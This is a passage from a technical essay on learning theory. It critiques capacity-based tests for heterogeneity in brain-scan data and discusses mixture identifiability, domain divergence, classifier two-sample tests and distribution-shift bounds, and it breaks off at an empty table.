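The guarantee is weaker than it looks. Gorriz and colleagues use the same symbol, η, for the threshold on the error and for the probability that the bound fails, and they set it to 0.5. Taken literally, this allows the bound to fail half the time. In the example with 100 participants, this setting lowers the required accuracy from 72% to 66%. The theorem then no longer guarantees a low false positive rate, so the rate has to be checked by simulation. The theorem also concerns the average training error of randomly varied classifiers, whereas CUBV uses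 a cross-validated error. The theorem's proof works for one λ at a time, and Gorriz later warned that choosing λ after seeing the data requires an additional allowance.

If we keep η at 5%, the test misses many real but small differences. Suppose one feature has a bell-shaped distribution in each group, with centres half a standard deviation apart. The best classifier is right about 60% of the time, so with D = 2 the test needs about 510 participants. An ordinary t-test has an 80% chance of detecting the same difference with 128 participants.

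### Simulations with two to six clusters

Gorriz and colleagues tested CUBV on simulated samples of 20 to 500 points in one to six dimensions, with two to six clusters. They used a linear support vector machine and ten folds. In one set of simulations, they drew a new sample for each of 100 or more repetitions. In the other, they drew a single sample and repeatedly divided it into folds, since a real laboratory has only one sample.

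In some simulations, both classes came from the same distribution, so there was no effect to find. A permutation test at the 5% level should then report a difference about 5% of the time. Gorriz and colleagues found higher rates for ordinary cross-validation in some set-ups, while the rate for CUBV stayed below 5%.

The p-value formula in the paper would by itself produce a small excess. It divides the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data by the number of shuffles plus one. Gorriz and Suckling had also added one to the numerator, because the real arrangement is one of the possible arrangements. Without this correction and with 100 shuffles, the real data can rank as low as sixth of 101 and still have a p-value below 5%. If all ranks are equally likely, a p-value below 5% occurs 5.9% of the time without the correction and 5.0% of the time with it.

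The results of repeating the test on a single sample are hard to interpret as a false positive rate. A 5% test is supposed to be wrong about one sample in 20, and most ways of dividing such a sample into folds are likely to show the same spurious difference. The rate over 100 divisions of one sample can therefore be high even if the test is wrong about only 5% of samples.

When there was a real effect, cross-validation accuracy varied more as the number of clusters increased, although additional features partly offset this. For each number of clusters, Gorriz and colleagues averaged over every way of splitting the clusters into two equal groups. There is one such split for two clusters, three for four and ten for six. By their count, a line can separate the groups in the only split of two clusters, but fails for a third of the splits of four and 70% of the splits of six. Because the number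 of clusters and the share of non-separable splits increased together, these averages cannot show which made the accuracy vary.

For four clusters in the plane, CUBV accepted a difference in the two groupings that a line can separate once the sample had more than 50 points. In the third grouping, which a line cannot separate, it did not accept a difference at any size up to 500. All three samples had four clusters, so the number of clusters cannot explain the different results. The classes also differed in the third grouping, but the linear classifier could not use the difference, so a negative result from CUBV does not mean that two groups are alike.

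On average, CUBV's worst-case accuracy was close to the lower end of the confidence interval from nested cross-validation, a slower method that repeats the whole cross-validation procedure inside each training set. Gorriz and colleagues take this as support for both methods.

### Four hundred brain scans

The real data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large study that collects brain scans and clinical records. The sample had 400 participants, 100 in each of four groups: healthy people, patients with Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment whose diagnosis stayed the same, and people with mild cognitive impairment who later developed Alzheimer's. From 429 measurements per person, Gorriz and colleagues derived up to 20 features. They then paired the groups in all three possible ways:

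- healthy and stable impairment against Alzheimer's and worsening impairment;
- healthy and worsening impairment against Alzheimer's and stable impairment;
- healthy and Alzheimer's against both kinds of impairment.

These pairings correspond to the three ways of dividing four simulated clusters into two pairs. If the four groups lay along a line in order of severity, a single threshold could separate the classes in the first pairing. In the second, the classes would alternate along the line, and in the third, one class would lie at both ends. Gorriz and colleagues also describe the second and third as the difficult pairings.

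As the sample size and the number of features grew, CUBV's worst-case accuracy rose almost steadily towards the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on all 400 people. When the diagnoses were shuffled, ordinary cross-validation in most cases reported differences more than 5% of the time. CUBV had trouble only with some small samples with many features.

Even after shuffling, the averages of the two classes were about 0.1 standard deviations apart. Gorriz and colleagues attribute this to several clusters in each class, but chance is enough to explain it. With 200 people in each class, the difference between two random class averages has a standard deviation of 0.1.

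Gorriz and colleagues knew the four diagnostic groups from the start and deliberately built the mixed classes from them, so their analysis of the scans did not test whether capacity can reveal heterogeneity.

### How large the VC bound is in practice

In the 2026 follow-up, Gorriz compared several upper bounds on the error, including one based on the VC dimension. The classifier was logistic regression, which finds a half-space by minimising a smooth measure of error. Gorriz simulated 60 samples for each setting and estimated the true error from 10,000 new points.

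Experiment I varied only the sample size, using two features and four clusters, two per class. The true error fell only slightly, from 0.229 with 50 points to 0.220 with 5,000. The table gives the average upper bounds at 95% confidence, calculated from the training error.

| Bound | 50 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.381 | 0.239 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.600 | 0.264 |
| VC | 1 | 0.441 |

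The VC bound was 1, and so uninformative, for all samples of up to 200 points. It fell to 0.827 with 500 points and to 0.669 with 1,000. Of the sample sizes tested, only 5,000 brought it below 0.5. By the VC inequality, a classifier with a training error of 0.22 needs about 2,900 points to bring the bound below 0.5, far more than most neuroimaging studies have. These values match the inequality when it is computed with the full Sauer–Shelah sum, which gives slightly lower values than the simplified formula printed in the paper.

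The Hoeffding bound is so much lower because it assumes a classifier chosen before seeing the data. Gorriz acknowledges that it gives no guarantee for a trained classifier, and uses it as a comparison that can be checked by simulation. In Experiment I, the bound was generally at or above the true error in at least about 95% of samples. The experiment used two features and one way of training, so this result may not hold for other set-ups.

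Gorriz also found that with small samples, bounds based on the training error were closer to the true error than bounds based on cross-validation, and attributed this partly to folds in which minority clusters are missing or rare. With 50 points, the Hoeffding bound exceeded the true error by 0.152 when calculated from the training error and by 0.165 when calculated from the cross-validated error. The Hoeffding allowance is 0.173 in both cases, so the first bound is closer only because the training error underestimates the true error by more. Experiment I also used four clusters throughout, so it cannot show that clusters contributed to the difference.

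The VC bound did no better on real scans. Gorriz used scans of 376 people, half healthy and half with Alzheimer's disease, and set 94 aside for testing. A neural network, trained without the diagnoses, compressed each scan to eight numbers. Classifiers that used only one of these numbers had training errors between 0.277 and 0.348. Their PAC-Bayes bounds ranged from 0.435 to 0.499, all below the 0.5 error rate of guessing, but their VC bounds ranged from 0.958 to 1. A classifier that used all eight numbers had an error of 0.277 in training and 0.287 on the 94 test scans, but its PAC-Bayes bound was 0.530 because the penalty for its weights was more than four times as large. None of these bounds estimates how many subgroups the patients form.

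### More clusters or a worse arrangement

Experiment II used five layouts in the plane, ordered by how hard they are for a linear classifier. The second and third both had four clusters. In the second, the classes lay mostly on opposite sides of a line, and the true error with 200 training points was 0.140. In the third, the clusters of the two classes alternated around a ring, and the error was 0.362, although the clusters were tighter than in the second. The fifth layout had ten alternating clusters, and the error was 0.501. More training data lowered the error in the intermediate layouts but not in the fifth.

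Since the five layouts differed in several ways at once, Experiment III varied the number of clusters and their arrangement separately. In the linear arrangement, each class had a main cluster with most of its points, and the two main clusters lay on opposite sides of the plane. Any further clusters lay closer to the boundary but mostly on their own class's side. In the alternating arrangement, the cluster centres were evenly spaced on a circle, and neighbouring clusters belonged to different classes. With 200 training points, the true errors were as follows.

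| Clusters in total | Linear arrangement | Alternating arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.492 |
| 6, 8 or 10 | about 0.20 | about 0.50 |

In the linear arrangement, going from four clusters to ten did not increase the error. In the alternating arrangement, the classifier did little better than guessing with just four clusters. The PAC-Bayes bound was below 0.5 in every linear sample, but in none of the alternating samples with four clusters. The VC bound was never below 0.5 in either arrangement, because with two features and 200 points it adds 0.907 to the training error for every layout.

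A line that cuts off one of the four alternating clusters misclassifies only 37% of new points, compared with the error of 0.492. Logistic regression does not find this line because the layout is symmetric. Rotating the plane by 180 degrees leaves both classes where they were, so if some weights minimised the average loss, the opposite weights would too. The loss has a single minimum, so the best weights are zero, which amounts to guessing. The high error therefore depends on the training method as well as on the hypothesis class.

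Gorriz presents these experiments as a refinement of the earlier work and concludes that a sample with several modes is not necessarily hard to classify. The experiments also contradict the general claim made in 2024 that a capacity measure detects samples with several modes. The VC dimension of lines is 3 in every row of the table, so it does not indicate the number of clusters, and neither does the classifier's error. An error near 0.5 can arise from four clusters, from ten, or from two classes that each have one mode at the same location, as in the simulations without an effect.

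Gorriz considers one other indicator, the number of observations per feature and cluster. With 200 points and two features, it is 25 for four clusters and 10 for ten clusters. The four alternating clusters had the higher value but also by far the higher error, and Gorriz cautions against treating the indicator as a full measure of complexity. Calculating the indicator also requires knowing the number of clusters in advance, so it cannot be used to find out whether a sample is mixed.

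The separability check is the part of the 2024 proposal that remains useful, for finding out whether a chosen classifier suits a known layout. A direct check does this better than a formula based on the VC dimension, because it counts the separable groupings correctly for every layout, including those with aligned centres. For each grouping, linear programming can quickly determine whether any weights and offset put all the centres on their correct sides.

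If the check fails, a different classifier may solve the problem. For the four alternating clusters, adding the squares and the product of the two features as inputs is enough. This raises the VC dimension from 3 to 6, and with sufficient data logistic regression then reaches an error of about 0.18, even though the sample still has four modes.

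## Why a capacity measure cannot identify mixed sources

Suppose two clinics each contribute half the records in a file, and each record contains one patient's diagnosis and two measurements. At clinic A, the first measurement is always −1, and patients are ill exactly when the second is positive. At clinic B, the first measurement is always +1, and patients are ill exactly when the second is negative. At both clinics, the second measurement is spread evenly from −1 to 1.

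Within each clinic, a horizontal line through zero separates the ill from the healthy without error. On the pooled file, even the best line is wrong about a quarter of the patients. Any line that is not vertical calls the patients above it ill at both clinics, or healthy at both. If that rule is right for A, it is wrong for B, and the line does best by passing above or below all of B's patients. They then all get the same diagnosis, which is wrong for half of them, or a quarter of the total. A vertical line does worse, because it gives everyone at a clinic the same diagnosis and is wrong about half of all patients.

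### Two clinics or one population

Now consider a single population in which half the people carry a gene variant. The first measurement is +1 for carriers and −1 for everyone else. The second is how far the level of a substance in the blood is above (positive) or below (negative) a cutoff. The substance makes carriers ill when it is below the cutoff and non-carriers ill when it is above. One nonlinear rule therefore covers everyone, because a patient is ill exactly when the product of the two measurements is negative.

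This population produces every combination of measurements and diagnosis with the same probability as the two clinics do. Any number calculated from the pooled sample therefore has the same distribution in both cases. If a test for mixed sources gives a false alarm on 5% of samples from the single population, it also flags only 5% of samples from the two clinics.

This applies to every sample-based capacity measure. For example, with 50 patients at each of the first measurement's two values, a line can cut each group in 51 places, and either side of the line can be labelled ill. That gives 2 × 51 × 51 = 5,202 labellings, or 5,198 after removing four duplicates. The count is the same whether the patients came from two clinics or one population.

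A search for clusters would find two, but they could be two clinics, or they could be carriers and non-carriers. More generally, we can divide any population into two artificial sources by tossing a coin for each patient, with a bias that depends on the patient's measurements and diagnosis. Combining the two sources gives back the original distribution, so every distribution that could come from a single population could also come from a mixture.

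The argument assumes that each patient comes from A or B at random. If an investigator takes exactly 50 patients from each, the first measurement is always evenly split, whereas only 8% of random samples of 100 from the single population are. But an investigator could also get an even split from the single population by recruiting exactly 50 carriers and 50 non-carriers.

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they looked for features whose relation to the label stays stable across sources. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe pooled data in which one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another 85% of the time. There are at least two ways in which two equally large sources could have produced these data:

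- The 75% feature is stable, and the other agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- The 85% feature is stable, and the other agrees 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data in their setting always allow such an alternative. They also ran tests on coloured images of handwritten digits, with shape and colour as the two features. In the test images, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A method that infers the sources from pooled data classified 67% of the test images correctly when shape was the stable feature, but only 18% when colour was stable. A method that received the true sources classified 66% correctly when shape was stable and 85% when colour was. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar example for graph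 data, where two methods that infer sources did worse than ordinary training.

### Telling the causes of a poor fit apart

Conflicting sources can also look like label noise. The pooled results of schools A and B, whose pass marks are 50 and 70, could equally come from a single school that tosses a coin to decide whether students who score between 50 and 70 pass.

The table shows how additional information would help separate the possible causes. The first three columns of results describe the error on new cases, and the last shows whether repeating the diagnosis or exam would give the same result. The sample is already large in every row except the first. In the rows without conflicting sources, the recorded source is unrelated to the inputs and the labels.

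| Cause of the poor linear fit | More data | A richer class | A separate linear classifier for each source | A second label for the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few data | error falls | usually no help | usually no help | same |
| One nonlinear rule | no change | error falls | no change | same |
| Conflicting sources that the inputs reveal (clinics A and B) | no change | error falls | error falls | same |
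| Conflicting sources that the inputs do not reveal (pass marks of 50 and 70) | no change | no change | error falls | same |
| Label noise | no change | no change | no change | may differ |

More data and a richer hypothesis class would not be enough for us to distinguish the two clinics from a nonlinear rule, or the two schools from label noise. We would also need source labels or repeated labels.

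Even these can leave doubt. No value of the first measurement occurs at both clinics, so clinic A might treat only non-carriers and clinic B only carriers, with the same nonlinear rule for everyone. We would need patients with the same measurements at both to tell whether the clinics' rules conflict. Repeated labels can also leave doubt, because a lasting trait that nobody recorded, such as exam nerves, could give a student the same result twice. Agreement between repeated labels therefore rules out only noise that varies from one occasion to the next.

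Knowing that certain patients came from the same source can be enough to distinguish a mixture from a single population, even without knowing which source it was. Suppose the file lists patients in pairs, and both members of a pair always attended the same clinic. With clinics A and B, the two always have the same first measurement, whereas they would match only half the time if the clinics drew their patients at random from the single population.

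*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) shows that if data from m sources come in groups of 2m − 1 independent observations, each group from one source, then no other mixture of m or fewer sources produces the same distribution of groups. This holds whatever the sources' distributions are. Smaller groups are not enough in general, so two sources can require groups of three. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) shows that pairs are enough if the sources are jointly irreducible. For two sources, this means that neither distribution is a mixture containing the other, which is true of clinics A and B. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) notes that we cannot recover the sources from single observations without further assumptions, except in trivial cases.

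### Sources that agree

If clinic B adopted clinic A's rule, the horizontal line through zero would classify every patient correctly, and it would still do so if ten more clinics joined with the same rule. How well a line fits is therefore no evidence of whether the data come from one source or several. Likewise, in Gorriz's 2026 simulations, a line worked for ten clusters in one arrangement and failed for four in another.

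Sources that share the same best classifier can still differ in how useful their data are. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, proved that a learner may be unable to tell the useful sources from the others. The learner receives a separate dataset from each of many sources and wants a classifier for one target population. The excess error of a classifier is its generalisation error minus the lowest in the class. The theorem makes these assumptions:

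- The class has finite VC dimension, and one classifier h* in it is the best for the target and for every source.
- For each source, the excess error on the target is at most a constant times the source's excess error to the power 1/ρ. The number ρ, called the transfer exponent, is small for informative sources and infinite for those that may be useless.
- In each population, the probability that a classifier disagrees with h* is at most a constant times its excess error to the power β. This limits label noise: β = 1 means little noise, and β = 0 imposes no limit.

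If β is less than 1, each source supplies fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, and there are enough sources, a learner with no other information cannot guarantee a better rate than the target data alone would allow. With 1,000 target examples and β = 1/2, the guaranteed excess error is of order 0.01, however many sources there are. But a learner that is also given a ranking of the sources by transfer exponent can reduce the excess error below any chosen level, given enough sources.

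In the proof, good sources always supply one particular input with its correct label. Noisy sources rarely supply this input, and their labels for it are correct only slightly more often than chance. But by chance, some noisy sources supply only this input, always with the wrong label, so they look just like good sources that follow the opposite rule. When there are enough noisy sources, too many of them look this way for the good sources to be picked out.

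The learner in this theorem has examples already grouped by source. Someone with a pooled file lacks that grouping, so the limit applies to them too.

The limit on examples per source is two when β = 1/2 and 18 when β = 0.1. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, removed this limit by proving a similar result for any number of examples per source. However, their proof needs at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources with n examples each, which is ten billion sources for n = 10 and β = 1/2. Pooling all the data is nearly optimal if the number of sources grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n, or if β = 1, regardless of the number of sources. Hanneke and Xu left open what happens between these extremes, where most real collections of datasets probably lie.

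### Testing whether any classifier in the class fits

We have to show that a class fits badly before asking why, which means finding a lower bound on the generalisation error of its best classifier. A held-out test set gives only an upper bound, because it measures the error of one classifier and another in the class might do better.

For lines in the plane, we can calculate a lower bound on generalisation error. Suppose the best-fitting line misclassifies 25% of a sample of 1,000 patients. The line with the lowest generalisation error does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 95% confidence, its empirical error exceeds its generalisation error by at most 3.9 percentage points. Since no line has an empirical error below 25%, this line's generalisation error is at least 21%. This bound shows that lines fit these patients badly, but it does not show why.

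For richer classes, even this conclusion may be out of reach. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, studied lower bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution, given n independent draws. If the class can fit N draws perfectly, the probability that such a bound is above zero is at most

α + n²/(2N).

If we draw a fixed list of N patients from the population, some classifier in the class labels every patient on it correctly. A valid bound for patients drawn from the list must therefore be zero with probability at least 1 − α. But n patients drawn from the list cannot be told apart from n patients drawn from the whole population unless someone appears twice, which happens with probability at most n²/(2N).

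For example, a two-layer network with about 200 million weights can fit any labels on 100 million distinct points in the plane. With 1,000 patients and α = 5%, a valid test has at most a 5.5% chance of showing that no such network is perfect. Rejecting the class at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would also be valid and would do almost as well.

If the class cannot fit the n observations perfectly, a positive lower bound is always available. Müller and colleagues give a simple one, α times the lowest empirical error. If the class can fit between n and about n² observations, whether such a bound is available depends on the class. They illustrate this with two examples from regression, which predicts a number instead of a label.

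The class of functions that take at most 1,600 different values contains one that exactly fits any given 100 observations with different inputs. But if a function in this class were perfect for the whole population, there would be at most 1,600 different outcomes, and 100 observations would include two equal outcomes with a probability of more than 95%. If all 100 outcomes differ, that is evidence that no function in the class is perfect for the population, even though some fit the sample exactly.

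The other example is linear regression without an intercept, measured by squared error. Müller and colleagues assume that the d features are normally distributed and that features and outcome have a joint density. If d is at least n + 2, the probability of a positive lower bound is at most

α + ½ √(n/(d − n − 1)).

With 100 participants, 10,101 features and α = 5%, that is 10%, no matter how far the true relation is from linear. This result shows that even a linear model can be impossible to reject when features greatly outnumber participants, although it does not cover linear classifiers.

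### Labellings that are harder to learn

The VC dimension makes no distinction between the labelling in which the clinics agree, which a line can produce, and the one in which they disagree, which it cannot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Homology*, criticise the measure for treating different labellings of a dataset as equal when some are harder to learn than others. They propose a measure that depends on how the data points are connected:

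1. Connect any two points that are within a chosen distance of each other.
2. Add the points one at a time in random order, and record how much each changes the number of connected groups, ignoring the sign.
3. Average each point's change over all orders, and scale the averages so that they add up to 1. A point's share μ is its influence.
4. Calculate the entropy, which is the sum of −μ ln μ over all points. It is highest when all points have equal influence.

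Zhang, Wang and colleagues apply this to rules that accept some strings of 0s and 1s and reject others. Suppose a rule accepts 1111, 0000 and 0001. The last two differ in one digit, so they are connected, while 1111 is connected to neither. Adding 1111 always creates a new group, and adding either of the others does so only if its neighbour has not been added yet. The average changes in the number of groups are 1, ½ and ½, which gives influences of ½, ¼ and ¼ and an entropy of 1.04.

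They then trained three types of recurrent network, which read a string one digit at a time, on three rules. The networks took longest to learn the rule that accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. No two accepted strings of equal length differ in just one digit, so these strings all have equal influence.

This is weak evidence for the measure. There were only three rules, and the entropy partly reflects how many strings a rule accepts. For strings of length 4, the slowest rule has an entropy of ln 8 = 2.08, but one of the easier rules has 2.30. The order reverses for longer strings, where the slowest rule accepts more strings than that easier rule. The result also depends on the chosen distance, and the exact calculation takes time proportional to n³2ⁿ for n points.

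The criticism is correct about what the VC dimension measures. The VC dimension ignores the labels because the VC inequality has to hold for every possible labelling. The proposed entropy depends on the labels if we calculate it only for the ill patients, but it still cannot distinguish two clinics from one population, because the ill patients have the same distribution of measurements in both cases.

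### When the sources do not matter, or can be found

Someone who only wants to predict diagnoses may not need to know the sources. The rule "ill if the product of the measurements is negative" is right for every patient in the file, whether they come from two clinics or one population. If the clinics agree, the horizontal line is right at both, even if the share of patients from each clinic changes.

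The sources matter when new patients differ from those in the file. Suppose clinic A starts to see patients whose first measurement is +1. If the clinics have conflicting rules, these patients are ill when the second measurement is positive, but if the nonlinear rule applies to everyone, they are ill when it is negative. Both explanations fit the existing file perfectly but give opposite predictions for every such patient.

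Assuming that each source's data has a particular shape, usually a normal distribution, can make the sources identifiable without source labels. Under the normal assumption, data with two peaks cannot come from a single source, and a large enough sample determines each source's centre, spread and share. Two equally large sources with the same spread produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The combined distribution of closer sources still differs from a normal distribution, but detecting the difference takes more data.

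The result is reliable only if the assumption holds. This method would count two sources in a single population of carriers and non-carriers whose blood levels cluster around different values. It would also count two clinics as one source if their measurements had the same normal distribution, even if their rules for diagnosis were opposite.

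## Comparing known sources with a class of limited capacity

If the file does record which school or clinic each person came from, VC theory can support tests of whether the sources differ. These tests compare how much of each source falls in the regions that a class can pick out, rather than counting the labellings the class can produce on the pooled points.

### A divergence relative to a class

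The divergence between two sources P and Q, relative to a hypothesis class, is

2 × the largest difference |P(region) − Q(region)| for the +1 region of any classifier in the class.

The divergence lies between 0 and 2. For example, suppose grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at school A and from 20 to 100 at school B. The region "20 points or more" contains all of B's students and 80% of A's, a difference of 0.2. No other threshold gives a larger difference, so the divergence relative to thresholds is twice this, or 0.4.

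Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke introduced this measure in *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (2004) to compare older readings with recent ones. They wanted an alternative to total variation, which allows every set of inputs instead of only the regions in a class. Total variation is too sensitive for practical use. For example, if the last decimal of a grade were always even at A and always odd at B, total variation would take its maximum value of 2, although the difference hardly matters.

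Total variation is also hard to estimate. If no grade occurs in both samples, the set of grades observed at A contains all of A's sample and none of B's. The estimate is then 2 even if the schools have the same distribution. The memorising rule has the same problem, and a finite VC dimension solves it here in the same way, by limiting how many ways the class can split the pooled sample. For m points from each source, Kifer and colleagues show that the probability of misjudging the difference by ε or more for at least one region in the class is below 4 G(2m) exp(−mε²/4), where G is the growth function.

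Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, express this as an error term. If the class has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true divergence exceeds the observed one by at most

4√((d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

For half-planes at 95% confidence, this is 0.65 with 1,000 points from each source, 0.23 with 10,000 and 0.08 with 100,000. No such guarantee exists for convex polygons, because the observed divergence for data on a circle is 2 whether or not the schools differ.

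The region with the largest difference also shows where the sources differ. To make the measure more sensitive to rare events, Kifer and colleagues divide each difference by the square root of the region's average probability across the two sources, or of 1 minus that average if that is smaller. Suppose an interval contained no readings last month and contains 1% of them this month. Under their bounds, we need about 4,600 readings from each month to be 99% sure that this change is real, compared with about 1.4 million without the adjustment.

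### Training a classifier to tell the sources apart

To calculate the observed divergence, we can train a classifier to predict the source of each point instead of its label. Suppose a region contains a share a of A's points and a share b of B's. The classifier that answers "A" inside the region and "B" outside it is wrong about 1 − a of A's points and b of B's. If the samples are equally large, its error is (1 − a + b)/2, so a − b equals 1 − 2 × error. The observed divergence is therefore

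2 × (1 − 2 × lowest error),

provided that the class also contains the reverse of each classifier. An error of 0.50 gives a divergence of 0, an error of 0.30 gives 0.8, and an error of 0 gives 2. In the example with the two schools, the best threshold assigns grades below 20 to A and all others to B. It is wrong about 80% of A's students and none of B's, so its error is 0.4 and the divergence is again 0.4.

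As with Rademacher complexity, the estimate is too low if training misses the best classifier, but it is too high if the class has too much capacity for the sample. With 50 students from each school and 100 measurements per student, a half-space can separate any two groups, so the observed divergence is 2 even if the schools are identical.

Testing the classifier on new points avoids this second problem. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

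1. Take equally many points from both sources, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle the points and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Calculate its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the sources have the same distribution, the number of correct answers on n test points is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. With 100 test points, 59 correct answers are enough to report a difference at the 5% level. This holds even for classifiers from a class of infinite VC dimension, because the test points are not used in training.

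Capacity instead affects the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the trained classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power at the 5% level is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable is below

(ε√n − 0.82)/√(1/4 − ε²).

With 100 test points, a classifier with 70% accuracy detects a difference between the sources more than 99% of the time, but one with 55% accuracy detects it only 26% of the time. With 1,000 test points, the classifier with 55% accuracy detects it 94% of the time. A simple classifier may miss a complicated difference, but a flexible one needs more training data, which leaves fewer points for the test.

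In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to compare conference papers from different research areas. With 138 to 394 test examples, it detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of areas. When both samples came from the same area, it indicated a difference in only 0.2% of trials.

The test has drawbacks when data are scarce. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that it loses power because it cannot use the whole sample for the final comparison and because counting correct answers is a coarse statistic. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) studied normal distributions with the same known covariance but possibly different means. In that setting, a test based on the accuracy of a standard linear classifier detects differences at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor that may still matter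 in small samples with many measurements.

### Error at a new source

A researcher may have labelled data from one source, S, and want to use the classifier at another source, T, that has supplied only inputs. Ben-David and colleagues bound the error at T. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ × observed divergence + 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

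The terms are as follows:

- The error on S is the classifier's generalisation error at the source with labels.
- The divergence uses disagreement regions, which are the sets on which two classifiers in the class give different labels. For thresholds, these are intervals.
- The square root allows for estimating the divergence from m unlabelled points per source. It contains 2d because Ben-David and colleagues put the VC dimension of the disagreement regions at no more than twice that of the class.
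- The joint error λ is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that a single classifier in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h be the researcher's classifier and h* the one that achieves λ. h can be wrong on T only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on T exceeds their rate on S by at most half the true divergence. They can disagree on S only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on T is therefore at most the error of h on S, plus half the true divergence, plus the errors of h* on both sources, which sum to λ. The square root term accounts for the difference between the true divergence and the observed one.

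Suppose grades are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 at A and from 20 to 100 at B, and that students pass from 50 points at A and from 60 at B. The threshold at 50 makes no errors at A. Half the divergence is 0.2. The joint error is 0.1, because the threshold at 60 is wrong about 10% of A's students and none of B's. If we knew the divergence exactly, the bound on the error at B would be 0.3, compared with an actual error of 0.125. Estimating the divergence from 5,000 unlabelled grades from each school adds 0.27 to the bound.

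Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory by classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, using the frequencies of 1,600 words and word pairs in each review. They had too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, so they estimated the divergence from the error of a linear classifier trained to tell product types apart. Classifiers for clothing reviews made more errors when their additional training data came from more distant product types.

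The bound also suggests when to stop using data from another source. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715, the bound is lowest when all other reviews are ignored once there are about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews. More reviews of other products would reduce random error, but they would not remove the bias from the difference between products.

### Identical inputs and opposite rules

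A classifier that predicts the source from the inputs cannot detect a difference in labelling rules. If we remove the first measurement from the file of the two clinics with opposite rules, the remaining measurement has the same distribution at both. The divergence is then 0 for every class, and the classifier two-sample test finds a difference only at its false alarm rate. Yet a threshold that classifies every patient at A correctly misclassifies every patient at B.

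This difference appears in the bound only through the joint error λ. Every classifier's errors at the two clinics add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any error at B. Estimating λ requires labels from both sources, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a researcher with enough labels from T to do this would not need to borrow a classifier from S. They assumed that λ was negligible for the reviews, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product.

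When both sources have labels, we can compare errors instead of regions. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) uses the discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on two distributions. If two schools have pass marks of 50 and 70 and evenly spread grades, the discrepancy for the class of thresholds is 0.2. The threshold at 50, for example, makes no errors at the first school and misclassifies 20% of students at the second. For the two clinics without the first measurement, the discrepancy is 1, the highest possible value.

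*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) shows how to calculate this difference by reversing some labels before training, as Vapnik, Levin and LeCun did to measure the VC dimension. Here we reverse the labels from one source. If the two samples are the same size, the largest amount by which a classifier's error on that source can exceed its error on the other is 1 minus twice the lowest error on the combined data. Reversing the other source's labels instead gives the largest difference in the opposite direction.

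A large discrepancy can come from different inputs as well as different rules. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a test of only whether the rules differ. A classifier predicts the source from the inputs and the label, and the test weights each point from the second source by the ratio of the two input densities. This weighting gives the inputs the same distribution at both sources. If the rules are also the same, every classifier has a weighted accuracy of 1/2, so a clearly higher accuracy is evidence that the rules differ. The test needs overlapping inputs, so it could not compare the two clinics with the first measurement included.

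### Differences that do not affect the classifier

The divergence can also be large when the classifier would work well on the new data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red, and then gets new photos in which that pixel is yellow. A classifier that looks only at this pixel separates old photos from new ones without error, so the divergence is 2 and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is useless. Aaronson and colleagues object that a small divergence is too strong a condition, which real applications almost never meet.

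Their alternative is to limit classifiers to at most k of n features. If the class has VC dimension at most d for any fixed choice of k features, then the class that allows every choice has VC dimension at most 4d + 10k ln n. For half-spaces that use three of 1,000 features, this bound is about 223, compared with a VC dimension of 1,001 for half-spaces that use all of them.

Suppose the true rule also uses at most k features. With on the order of (d + k ln n)/ε training examples, up to a logarithmic factor, every classifier of this kind that fits the sample perfectly has an error of at most ε on any new distribution that preserves the joint distribution of the features used by the classifier or by the true rule. All other features can change arbitrarily.

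The condition has to include the classifier's features. A rule that recognises cats and dogs correctly when the pixel is red, but swaps them when it is yellow, would fit the training photos perfectly and be wrong about every new one. The distributions do not have to match exactly. If every event with probability at least ε in the new data had at least r times that probability in training, about 1/r times as many examples are enough.

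Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the idea with US census data. They trained logistic regression on people in California to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and tested it on people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many columns the classifier used. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two income groups.

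| Columns used, on average | New cases from California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
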